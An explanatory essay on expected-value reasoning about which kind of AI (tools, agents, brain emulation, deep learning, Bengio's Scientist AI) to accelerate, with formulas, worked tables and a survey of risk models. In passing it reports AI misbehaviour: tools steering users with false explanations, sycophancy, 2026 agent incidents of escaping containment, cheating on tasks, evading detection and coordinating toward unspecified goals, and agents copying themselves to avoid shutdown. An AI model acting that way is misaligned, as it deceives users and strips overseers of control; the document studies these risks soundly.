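# Expected-value reasoning about accelerating AI when it is unclear which architecture arrives first

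## The decision: which kind of AI to speed up, and why the order might matter

People who fund, build or regulate artificial intelligence can change how fast it develops. A foundation can pay for a research group, a laboratory can publish a method or keep it to itself, and a government can subsidize data centers. More investment, publication or compute (the processing power that AI systems train and run on) probably makes some kind of AI arrive sooner. But researchers are working on several kinds at once, and nobody knows which will first be able to do most intellectual work as well as skilled people do. So whether speeding up AI is good may depend on which kind is sped up, and on how that kind affects the timing and dangers of the others.

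Some people conclude that we should speed up the right kind of AI, while others with much the same beliefs about which kind is dangerous recommend the opposite.

### Tools and agents

Most of this argument depends on the distinction between a "tool" and an "agent", which got its usual name from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected this distinction.

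Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. When a driver asks for a way across town, the program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, follow the route or ignore it. The program does not try to get the driver to take that route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

He then wrote out tools and agents as two-step instructions. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. A tool then shows the user the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well, while an agent carries the action out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is told to arrange an overseas vacation, breaks the job into parts, makes a plan and carries out every step itself. Tool-like AI answers, predicts or plans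 on request without itself pursuing goals in the world, whereas agentic AI chooses and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal.

Karnofsky thought that a generally capable system in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer than the same system in agent mode. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test any goal they later meant to give an agent. He also thought that people should expect tools by default, since practically all existing software could run as a tool. The proposal depends on cleanly separating the calculating step from the acting step, and he said he was not highly confident that intelligence in general works this way.

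In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed much of this on the institute's behalf. He pointed out that most code already acts without waiting for a person's approval. A car applies its stability control without first suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. That seems right, and it considerably weakens Karnofsky's appeal to what software normally does.

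Yudkowsky's more serious objection concerns the display step. A chess program that recommends a pawn move has searched billions of move sequences, more than any user could read, so it has to choose a short explanation. If it chooses the explanation by how well things turn out when the user follows it, a false explanation can score higher than a true one. A system that only gives advice could therefore still steer people. Yudkowsky did not claim that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he allowed that a planning tool might be the best design. But his argument does mean that someone has to estimate how safe tools are rather than assume they are safe by definition.

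### A matter of degree

No sharp line separates tools from agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) finds no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and settles for four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so;
- its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation;
- it behaves as if in pursuit of a particular objective;
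- it makes long-term plans and executes them step by step.

Google Maps does fairly well on the first of these, since nobody tells it which roads to use, and scores close to nothing on the second. Even there one could quibble. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that countless drivers do follow the program's directions, and that their doing so changes the traffic. (Gwern's larger claim is that tools tend to become agents, because people want to be at their destination and do not especially want advice about driving there.)

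*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) breaks agency down differently, into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. A program in a sealed-off computer has a few if a human operator reads its output. This breakdown is useful to a funder because different projects add different components. A better model of how traffic behaves adds intelligence, and would serve a route planner and a self-driving car equally well. Permission to make payments adds affordances, and is mainly useful to an agent.

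Agents built from a language model fall somewhere in between. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that the model by itself cannot form memories or carry out a long-term plan. Programmers get around this with scaffolding, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and passes its outputs on, so that the whole system acts as an agent.

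*AI Wellbeing* uses the example of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant keeps a long record of what it has observed. The software uses the language model to score these memories for importance and pick out the ones relevant to the current situation, and a cycle of observing, reflecting and planning produces the inhabitant's behavior. Although each call to the model looks like a question put to a tool, the loop as a whole behaves like a fairly harmless agent.

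Bengio and colleagues describe the same conversion as a hazard. Somebody asks a non-agentic system what to do to reach a goal, does it, reports what happened, and asks again. Turning Karnofsky's tool into his agent may therefore take quite little in practice, perhaps one loop of ordinary code around a capable enough model. By the definitions above, the language model is tool-like and the assembled system is agentic, so anyone estimating the probability that tools come first has to decide beforehand how to classify these hybrids.

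### What "first" means, and why it could matter

A route is a line of development that could lead to general capability, meaning the ability to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people. Three such routes are tool-like AI, agents built on language models, and AI that copies the workings of the brain. Arrival order refers to which route reaches general capability first, regardless of which launched a product or won at Go earlier.

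Treating AI's arrival as a single date is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues think there may never be a definite moment when AI becomes general, because abilities develop unevenly: a system can master 200 languages or beat almost everyone at programming contests and still lag elsewhere. In their view, risk rises steadily as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve. The idea of an order still makes sense if one route is years ahead of the rest, but a lead of only weeks is worth very little because nobody could do much with it. One commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the 2012 post, expected tools and agents to arrive about that close together. The commenter reasoned that whoever has the technology for a generally capable tool will also have the technology for a generally capable agent, and that people will want agents no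 less than they do now.

If the first system's lead is long enough, it can help with whatever comes after it. Karnofsky hoped that a generally capable tool would be good enough at thinking through the problem of safe agents to make earlier work on that problem unnecessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument about superintelligence and nanotechnology ten years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). If superintelligence came first, it could speed up the design of defenses against self-replicating nanomachines and so shorten the period in which the world was vulnerable to them. The order matters because nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence less dangerous.

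The first system also affects the conditions under which the next one arrives. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software. If emulations came before AI of artificial design, that AI might still bring a second transition when it arrived. Bostrom expected the second transition to be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. He also thought the AI would probably be easier to control, because the gap in ability between it and its controllers would be smaller. But the world would have to survive two transitions instead of possibly just one. He judged that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

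Tool-like AI followed by agentic AI is a sequence of the same form. One might say on Bostrom's behalf that the parallel is limited, because emulations would be agents themselves, whereas a tool helps only if people ask it the right questions and heed the answers.

A lead for tools could even make things worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that tool-like language models pose no direct existential threat but are an accelerant for later agents. An overhang is unused capability that a later advance can draw on all at once. Here it would be excellent forecasting and planning capabilities that people had built for their own use, which the first serious agent could use without having to develop them.

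### Expected value with two outcomes

Since nobody knows which architecture will arrive first, the choice has to rest on probabilities. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the simplest version, the arrival of general capability either goes well, which counts as 1, or ends in catastrophe, which counts as 0, so the expected value is the probability that it goes well. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends a very similar rule called "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, though he calls it a rule of thumb at best.

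Suppose, using invented numbers, that things go well with probability 0.9 if tool-like AI comes first and 0.7 if agentic AI comes first, and that the two are equally likely to be first.

- Without the grant, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80.
- A grant for tool-like AI raises the chance that tools come first to 0.6. The expected value becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, so the grant looks good.
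- Now suppose the grant also brings general capability forward, so that less safety research is finished in time, and both chances of a good outcome drop by 0.03. The expected value becomes 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.79, and the grant does harm.

The benefit of changing the order here is 0.02, which is the 0.1 shift in the odds times the 0.2 gap in safety between the two kinds. If losing preparation time reduces safety by more than 0.02, the loss outweighs the benefit. If the gap in safety were only 0.1, a reduction of more than 0.01 would outweigh it. A full formula needs more terms, but even in this simple version, whether the change helps or harms depends on differences of one or two percentage points, and nobody can measure these quantities nearly that precisely.

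Expected value has the advantage of assessing likelihood and severity separately before combining them. Bengio and colleagues stress that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. A well-known abuse of this reasoning is to argue that even an infinitesimal chance of averting catastrophe justifies any expense. Karnofsky rejected that argument in the 2012 post and noted that prominent people at the Singularity Institute seemed to reject it too. The example above does not rely on tiny probabilities.

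### Differential technological development

Bostrom's 2002 paper also supplied a principle that people on several sides of this debate invoke, differential technological development. He reasoned that a ban will probably fail against any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order. He concluded that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible. The 2014 book, in a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes, adds that it matters who develops a technology and in what context, as well as when, and that funding can change these circumstances.

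It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because it would help against other risks. By his 2014 book, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad on balance, in part because it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger people are currently discussing. He also objects to the original argument because getting superintelligence early would make matters worse if it helped attackers with nanotechnology more than it helped defenders. His other examples are just as hard to classify. A missile shield, for instance, protects a country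 but may also tempt it to strike first.

The same goes for tools and agents. Tool-like AI is protective if it mainly helps people prepare for agents, but dangerous if it mainly develops planning skills that agents can then use. A funder cannot use the principle to determine which effect is larger.

### Three recommendations

*LLMs as a planning overhang* shows how easily the advice flips. It takes agents to be the dangerous kind, and considers restricting them while promoting tools. Then it observes that people seem set on making agents anyway, and considers hurrying the agents along and holding the tool planners back. Together with the older proposal to go slower, that makes three recommendations to compare:

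- Speed up the safer kind: put money, research and compute into tool-like AI, so that it reaches general capability first and can help people get ready for agents.
- Build agents sooner: since agents are coming in any case, let them arrive while the stock of planning skill and hardware they could draw on is still small.
- Slow down: delay agents, or AI in general, because fast development may, as Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, warns, produce extremely powerful AI before society has worked out how to use it well.

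A government could fund tools and restrict agents in the same budget, but trying to build agents sooner would conflict with restricting them.

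## How the expected value is calculated

The simple grant example assumed that a grant shifts the odds of which architecture arrives first and reduces the time to prepare, but it derived neither effect. A grant can change the order of arrival only by changing the arrival dates, which also changes the time left to prepare. A better calculation therefore derives both effects from the dates. The model below uses invented numbers. A funder cannot use it to decide what to do, but it shows which inputs the answer depends on and how much they must change to alter the answer.

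### The formula

A lever is anything that changes the pace or direction of development, such as a grant, a published method or a new data center. The calculation uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that tool-like AI reaches general capability before agentic AI does.
- V_T and V_A are the chances of a good outcome if tools or agents, respectively, come first.
- g_T and g_A are the amounts by which those two chances rise with each extra year of preparation.
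- a_T and a_A are the numbers of years by which the lever brings tools and agents forward.
- d is the resulting rise in p.

If nobody pulls the lever, the expected value is p·V_T + (1 − p)·V_A. Pulling it raises the chance that tools come first to p + d. It also takes away a_T years of preparation if tools come first, and a_A years if agents do, so the expected value becomes (p + d)(V_T − g_T·a_T) + (1 − p − d)(V_A − g_A·a_A). Subtracting one from the other gives the change in value:

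> d(V_T − V_A) − [(p + d)·g_T·a_T + (1 − p − d)·g_A·a_A]

The part before the bracket is the gain from changing the order in which the architectures arrive, as in the grant example. The part inside the bracket is the harm from lost preparation, weighted by how likely each architecture is to arrive first after the acceleration.

The years a_T and a_A refer to the final arrival dates, so if a burst of funding uses up the easy improvements and progress then slows, only the remaining difference in arrival date counts. The terms g_T and g_A are net of the risks the world faces while it waits. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of it will at some point remove less risk than the year adds through the possible arrival of other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. After that point g is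 negative, and the bracket becomes a reason to accelerate AI.

### Where the shift in the odds comes from

The rise in p depends on how close the race is. Suppose the gap, defined as the date tools arrive minus the date agents arrive, is normally distributed with a mean of 1.27 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. Tools come first when the gap is negative, which has a probability of 40%.

Suppose that a lever brings tools forward by one year and doesn't change when agents arrive. The mean gap shrinks to 0.27 years, and the chance that tools come first rises to almost 48%, so d is about 7.9 percentage points. This increase comes from the futures in which tools would otherwise have arrived less than a year after agents. If agents would have arrived three years before tools, they now arrive two years before, and the order stays the same.

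Spillover is the share of a speed-up on one route that also brings the other route forward. If half of the one-year speed-up spills over, agents also arrive six months sooner, the gap narrows by only six months, and d falls to 3.9 points. With full spillover, both routes arrive a year sooner and d is zero.

### A worked example

Let the chance of a good outcome be 90% if tools come first and 75% if agents do. Let an extra year of preparation be worth 0.5 points if tools come first and 2 points if agents do. (It makes sense for g_T to be the smaller of the two, because people can go on preparing for agents after tools have arrived.) A lever that brings tools forward by one year then has these effects, all in percentage points:

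| Spillover | Rise in p | Gain from changed order | Cost of lost preparation | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 1.18 | 0.24 | +0.94 |
| One half | 3.9 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.19 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −1.40 |

Spillover reduces the shift in the odds toward tools. It also makes agents arrive sooner in the futures where they still come first, which is where preparation is most valuable. Accelerating tools does more harm than good once spillover exceeds about 0.4, even though tools are 15 points safer than agents at every level of spillover.

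We can also fix the spillover and calculate how much safer tools would have to be to justify the speed-up. The required advantage is about 3 points with no spillover and 20 points with a spillover of one half. Two people who agree about the dangers of tools and agents could therefore still disagree about the grant, because they disagree about how much tool research helps people who build agents. They might also disagree about the value of preparation time. With a spillover of one half, the lever would break even if a year of preparation before agents were worth 1.3 points instead of 2.

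Proposals for speeding up a particular kind of AI often rest on a judgment of this sort. *Connectomics Seems Great from an AI X-Risk Perspective* supports faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which would make brain emulation more plausible. It predicts that the maps will help only slightly with understanding the cortex's learning algorithm, which builders of brain-like AI would want to know. In the formula, this is a claim of low spillover, and the case for connectomics would be much weaker if it were false.

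### How close the race is

The same inputs give quite different expected values if the race is closer, more lopsided, or harder to predict. In this table, tools again arrive one year earlier.

| Expected lag of tools (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Chance that tools come first | Rise in that chance (points) | Net change without spillover (points) | Break-even spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
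| 0.51 | 2 | 40% | 19.7 | +2.66 | 0.68 |
| 1.27 | 5 | 40% | 7.9 | +0.94 | 0.42 |
| 2.54 | 10 | 40% | 3.9 | +0.37 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 16% | 5.3 | +0.69 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 5 | 2% | 1.3 | +0.18 | 0.08 |

The three rows with a 40% chance show that p alone does not determine how effective a speed-up is. Two forecasters might both give tools a 40% chance, one because the two kinds are likely to arrive close together and the other because their dates could be decades apart. The first forecaster should think a year's speed-up is about five times as effective as the second should.

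For a route that is ten years behind, the net change without spillover is small but still positive, because speeding up one that almost never arrives first uses up almost no preparation time. The tolerance for spillover nearly disappears, so a funder who backs such a route has to be confident that no more than about a twelfth of the speed-up will leak to agents.

*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* reaches a similar conclusion about a real long shot, brain emulation. Its very simple estimate puts the value of a $100 million investment at 0.3 "bp/bn", presumably hundredths of a percentage point of risk averted per billion dollars. Most of that value comes from one narrow scenario, in which emulations somehow make large reductions in risk possible and a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. The post considers both unlikely. Without a moratorium,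 emulation has little chance of arriving first, and d in the formula would be close to zero.

### Changing the signs

The formula also covers the two rival recommendations, which are to build agents sooner and to slow down, with a delay entered as a negative number of years.

With the inputs of the worked example, delaying agents by one year while leaving tools alone is worth 2.22 points, more than twice as much as speeding up tools by a year. Both change the odds of which arrives first by the same amount, but the delay adds preparation time while the speed-up reduces it. Delaying both kinds by a year leaves the odds unchanged and is worth 1.40 points. The formula does not account for how hard each change is to bring about, and a year of delay may be much harder than a year of speed-up.

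Bringing agents alone forward by a year loses 2.47 points, so anyone who wants agents built sooner has to reject at least one of the inputs. They could deny that agents are the more dangerous kind to have first, or they could say that waiting makes agents more dangerous because the overhang grows. On the second view g_A is negative, and it would have to be below about −1.7 to justify building agents sooner. That means each year of delay would make an agents-first outcome at least 1.7 points worse, even after accounting for all the safety research done in that year. The formula allows this, but it is a strong claim.

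### If agents arrive later anyway

V_T covers everything that happens after tools arrive, however long it takes. If agents eventually follow, V_T is the probability that the arrival of tools goes well multiplied by the probability that the later arrival of agents then goes well too. If the first probability is 98%, the second must be about 92% for V_T to be 90%. Without a tool stage, the probability that the arrival of agents goes well was 75%. The worked example therefore depends on an unstated assumption that having tools first removes about two-thirds of the danger from agents.

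Without spillover, a much smaller improvement would be enough. The tool stage has its own 2% chance of failure, and to make up for that, the chance that agents later arrive safely must be at least 76.5%. Making up for the lost preparation as well raises the requirement to about 80%, so a tool stage is worth speeding up only if it makes the arrival of agents at least five percentage points safer. With a spillover of one half, the requirement is about 97%, and few people who worry about agents would believe the chance is that high.

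The requirement is lower if agents may never arrive. Suppose tools do nothing to make agents safer, so the later chance remains 75%, but people with good tools might decide they do not need agents. A 19% chance of that would justify the speed-up without spillover.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, examines the same structure with brain emulations in place of tools. He thinks most of the risk of developing emulations comes from their effect on the later shift to AI that programmers design from scratch, and that emulations would make this shift safer. Emulated researchers could think much faster than biological ones and provide far more feedback for training an AI in human values, and people would probably choose intelligent and ethical individuals to copy. He argues that if such a team could not build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be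 even less likely to do so.

Eth also acknowledges that if market forces decided who was copied, emulations might be profitable rather than ethical, and that a fiercely competitive economy could lead firms to neglect safeguards. The argument is weaker for tools because part of the improvement Eth hopes for comes from the character of the people copied, whereas with a tool, the same people keep making the decisions. A tool could still provide speed and technical insight, which may well be worth five points, but it is much less clear that it could be worth the 17 assumed in the worked example.

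### The value of finding out first

Suppose a funder has no idea how large the spillover is, and treats none and full as equally likely. Pulling the lever gains 0.94 points in one case and loses 1.40 in the other, for an average loss of 0.23. Leaving it alone is worth zero, so the funder should not pull it.

If the funder could learn beforehand whether there would be spillover, they would pull the lever only when there was none. They would gain 0.94 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.47 points. Without the information their expected gain was zero, so the information is worth 0.47 points, even though the research that provides it does not itself speed anything up.

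An imperfect study can still be useful if it is fairly accurate. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case, acting on its result is worth 0.24 points. If it is right less than about 60% of the time, the funder should ignore it, because even after an encouraging result the risk of the 1.40-point loss would be too large.

These figures assume that one can learn the spillover without pulling the lever. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where people find out how dangerous a technology is as time passes, from learning by doing, where they have to scale it up to find out. In their model scaling cannot be undone, so holding back has option value because bad news may come later. They show that a regulator who does not know how a firm learns gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology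 may scale in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

The same reasoning suggests a pilot if a funder can only measure spillover by speeding up tools. They could begin with a tenth of the full speed-up and continue only if there is no spillover. With no spillover, they end up with the full 0.94 points. With full spillover, they lose 0.14 points and stop. The average is 0.40 points, nearly as good as knowing the spillover in advance. A pilot works for a research grant, which the funder can decline to renew, but not for a published method, which can't be withdrawn once people know it.

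Information about the systems themselves has value for the same reason. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a decision-maker who does not know which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is the chance that a newly built system will cause catastrophe. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. The measured benefit was small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. He adds that tests are worth much less if the people in charge are unwilling or unable to act on the results. A spillover study is likewise worth much less if the funder has already made a decision before commissioning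 it.

### What the formula leaves out

With three or more routes, the gain from changing the order is the sum, over all routes, of the change in each route's chance of coming first times its chance of a good outcome. Eth compares AI designed from scratch, brain emulation, and "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying any particular person's. Like Bostrom in 2014, he considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous. He supports speeding up emulation provided that this raises the chance of emulation coming first, lowers the chance for AI designed from scratch, and does not raise the chance for neuromorphic AI.

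Given that ranking, the condition guarantees a gain from the changed order, whatever the exact values, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a good outcome is 90% for emulation, 75% for AI designed from scratch and 50% for neuromorphic AI. Each point of probability that moves from AI designed from scratch to emulation raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.15 points, and each point that moves to neuromorphic AI lowers it by 0.25. A lever could then give neuromorphic AI anything less than 0.6 points for every point it gives emulation and still improve the order. If it gave both of them two points, the overall chance would fall by 0.2 points, before counting any lost preparation. A funder who considers only tools and agents could overlook a loss like this if the work also helped a third kind of AI.

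**Correlated arrival dates.** Several routes use the same chips, researchers and money, so evidence that one will arrive sooner is often evidence that another will too. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, allowed for this kind of dependence within a single route, brain emulation. He treated computing power, project budgets, scanning technology and neuroscience as partially dependent random variables and derived a probability distribution for the arrival date.

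In the two-route formula, the correlation between the two arrival dates matters only through the standard deviation of the gap between them. If each date has a standard deviation of 5 years, a standard deviation of 5 years for the gap implies a correlation of 0.5. If the dates were independent, speeding up tools by one year would raise their chance of coming first by about 6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.9, the increase would be about 17 points, because the two kinds would tend to arrive close together. But a correlation that high probably means that the routes share most of their inputs, so a lever that works on those inputs will have a large spillover. The higher d may therefore be available only to levers that affect something specific to tools.

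The formula treats V_A as fixed while tools speed up, but rivals' reactions could change it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score in the race is its capability minus that level. In the model, cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning and encourages the others to cut theirs.

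Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. We cannot estimate the size of the effect among real laboratories from a stylized game, but in the worked example it would not have to be large to cancel the gain. If builders of agents reacted to faster tools by cutting corners, and this lowered V_A by 1.8 points, the whole gain of 0.94 points would be lost. If they reacted by speeding up, the effect would be the same as that of spillover, even if no technical knowledge had passed between the two routes.

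V_T is subject to a selection effect because it is the chance of a good outcome *given that tools come first*. Tools are expected to arrive later than agents, so they mostly come first when they arrive unusually early or agents arrive unusually late. With the correlation of 0.5 mentioned above, tools that come first arrive on average about 2.4 years before their expected date, and agents that come first arrive about 1.6 years before theirs.

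Someone who estimates V_T by imagining tools on their expected date is therefore counting on 2.4 years of preparation that will not be there. At the assumed rates, correcting this takes 1.2 points off V_T and 3.2 points off V_A, so the safety advantage of tools grows from 15 points to 17. Here the correction favors speeding up tools, but with other values it could go the other way. (A smaller error concerns the futures in which the order flips. Tools overtake agents there by less than a year, so general capability arrives less than a year sooner and the formula slightly overstates the cost. This amounts to about 0.02 points.)

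### Published models

Explicit calculations are rare in this field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk typically expresses uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. The main exceptions differ from the formula above in what they leave open.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram of the combinations of events that would make a system fail. It traces how a self-improving AI might seize control from humanity and includes interventions that might prevent this. Such a model can help people choose between safety measures, but it covers only the ways one kind of AI could go wrong, so it is not designed to assess whether a different kind should come first.

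The published work closest to this formula is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which summarizes an attempt to map the main disagreements about AI risk in software that also accepts probability estimates. It covers several routes to what the project calls high-level machine intelligence, including current deep learning, brain emulation and neuromorphic AI. The software estimates when each route would have the hardware and ideas it needs, and uses the earliest date as the arrival date. The kind of system that arrives and the time available for safety research both affect the later parts of the model. In principle, one could run the model with and without a speed-up on one route and compare the risk. This comparison would address the same question as the formula, with far more detail about how p and V are determined.

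The project defines its routes as ways of building a system and treats whether the result behaves like an agent as a separate, later question. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, a post from the same project, makes agent-like behavior one of the influences on whether a system seeks power over people. This separation seems better when the same language model can serve as a tool or as part of an agent. It also means that "tools first" has no single place in the model, so a user would have to estimate the probability of producing an agent separately for each route.

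According to the post, the model's logic is more binary than is justified, the model does not allow for recovery from a temporary loss of control, and it omits worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. That omission matters a good deal for a sequence in which safe tools coexist with dangerous agents.

Other models treat time more carefully but include only one route. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against the background risk of extinction while people wait. It is best to wait as long as the relative yearly gain in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk. If launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when launch risk reaches about 1%. With a background risk of 1% a year, that threshold rises to about 9%.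 Binder notes that a government that fears for its own survival will use a higher background risk than humanity as a whole should, and will therefore launch too early. Publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if it lowers launch risk enough for such a government to launch, but not enough for launching to be best for everyone else.

Bostrom's 2026 model also has one route, but it lets the value of time vary. Safety research progresses moderately before general capability exists, very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers can study the actual system, and then more slowly again. When the decision-maker can choose both the speed of development and the length of a pause before deployment, the best plan is sometimes to develop the capability quickly and then pause. The formula cannot represent that plan because it counts preparation only until general capability arrives.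 If a pause after that point were reliable, g_T and g_A would both be smaller, and so would the expected loss from acceleration. These reductions would not apply if competition made a pause impossible.

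## The case for speeding up the safer kind so that it comes first

In the worked example, tools were 15 points safer than agents by assumption. Anyone who wants to accelerate a real kind of AI for the sake of safety has to explain why that kind is safer and why it needs help to come first. Some people make this case for whole brain emulation, and others for deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, which produced today's language models. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, makes it for a new kind of system that would have no goals of its own. He sees the agents that companies now build with deep learning as the danger.

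### The argument for accelerating deep learning

The deep-learning version concerns human extinction only, and sets aside harms such as job losses and propaganda. It runs as follows:

1. Deep learning is about as safe as AI gets. People can interpret the models fairly easily. The models are passively safe, which means they do nothing until someone asks, and short-sighted, which means they don't plan for distant results. They are easy to correct with feedback, and they run in large data centers that people can shut down.
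2. Evolution can produce much more intelligent and dangerous systems. It has already produced human beings, and its products are unlikely to be friendly or easy to understand.
3. As computing power grows, someone will eventually be able to simulate evolution on a computer and obtain such a system.
4. Deep learning is ahead for now, and better models would improve people's chances of working out how to make AI friendly before the evolved kind arrives.

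The conclusion is that people should extend deep learning's lead as far as possible by training the largest models they can, improving the algorithms and using the results throughout the economy.

Supporters make one exception, for new general-purpose computing hardware. They would not accelerate it, because it would also bring simulated evolution closer. They say better deep-learning algorithms do not have this effect. In the formula's terms, they claim that hardware has a large spillover to the evolved kind and algorithms have almost none.

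That seems reasonable, but training the largest possible models takes a great many chips, and buying them helps fund the next generation of chips. Critics of a closely related argument complained that excitement about language models had already led every chipmaker to work on hardware for them. The exception may still hold if those chips suit neural networks and little else, but the main recommendation undermines it if the chips are also good for simulating evolution.

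### How well the five properties hold up

Supporters concede that building agents from language models weakens two of the five properties, passive safety and short-sightedness. They think the other three are enough, since an evolved system would have none of the five. They also point out that developers could preserve passive safety and short-sightedness by making an agent ask permission before it acts and consider only effects within a limited area and period.

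Critics objected that Auto-GPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, was already not passively safe, and that nobody could be sure larger models would stay short-sighted. The reply that developers can build cautious agents is true, but they may not build them. Events since then favor the critics. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from mid-2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

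The remaining three properties are also weaker than the argument needs.

Supporters of language models only need them to be easier to interpret than an evolved system, which is plausible. But when critics called the models inscrutable arrays of numbers, supporters answered that researchers can already study a model's picture of the world and detect whether it believes a statement or is lying, which overstates what anyone can do reliably. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats whether a capable model's outputs reflect its internal beliefs as an open problem. Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because changing an intermediate step often leaves the model's final answer the same, which suggests that the written steps don't fully reflect how the model reached it.

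Training a model on people's ratings of its answers rewards it for its effect on the raters. Bengio and colleagues think this pushes models toward steering people instead of answering them honestly, and they cite sycophancy as a current example.

A model that runs in only one data center is easy to shut down. Bengio and his coauthors note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could make as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. An agent with internet access might therefore escape shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, which would be much harder for a sealed-off model that answers questions.

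Critics also doubted that a "human-level" language model could exist. Language models are already much faster than people and easier to copy, so one that was at least as good as people at everything would be far better at many things. Supporters largely accepted this, but replied that what matters is whether people can use the models to augment human intelligence and so solve AI alignment. That reply makes the argument depend on how useful the models are for safety research, which isn't one of the five properties.

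### Freezing hardware instead

One objection is that if evolved AI depends on growing compute, people could freeze hardware development. That would slow simulated evolution and give safer approaches, such as the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, time to catch up. The main reply to the point about genetic enhancement was that genetically engineered superhumans might be more likely to cause extinction than the next language model, as the fate of the Neanderthals suggests. The critic answered that humans did not kill all other life and are themselves partly Neanderthal.

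A hardware freeze bears on whether to train the best model the existing hardware allows, though supporters of acceleration, who don't object to limiting hardware, say it doesn't. The reason for hurrying is that evolved AI might arrive first. If a freeze holds and evolved AI never arrives, deep learning doesn't need a longer lead, and accelerating it only uses up preparation time.

### How Scientist AI would work

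Bengio's alternative is called Scientist AI, and he founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. The system's core is a program called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words come next.

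The difference begins before training, when a process called contextualization puts every record in the training data into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code, and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a statement made by a particular source. For example, a claim X on a web page becomes "this source wrote X", with the date and other details attached.

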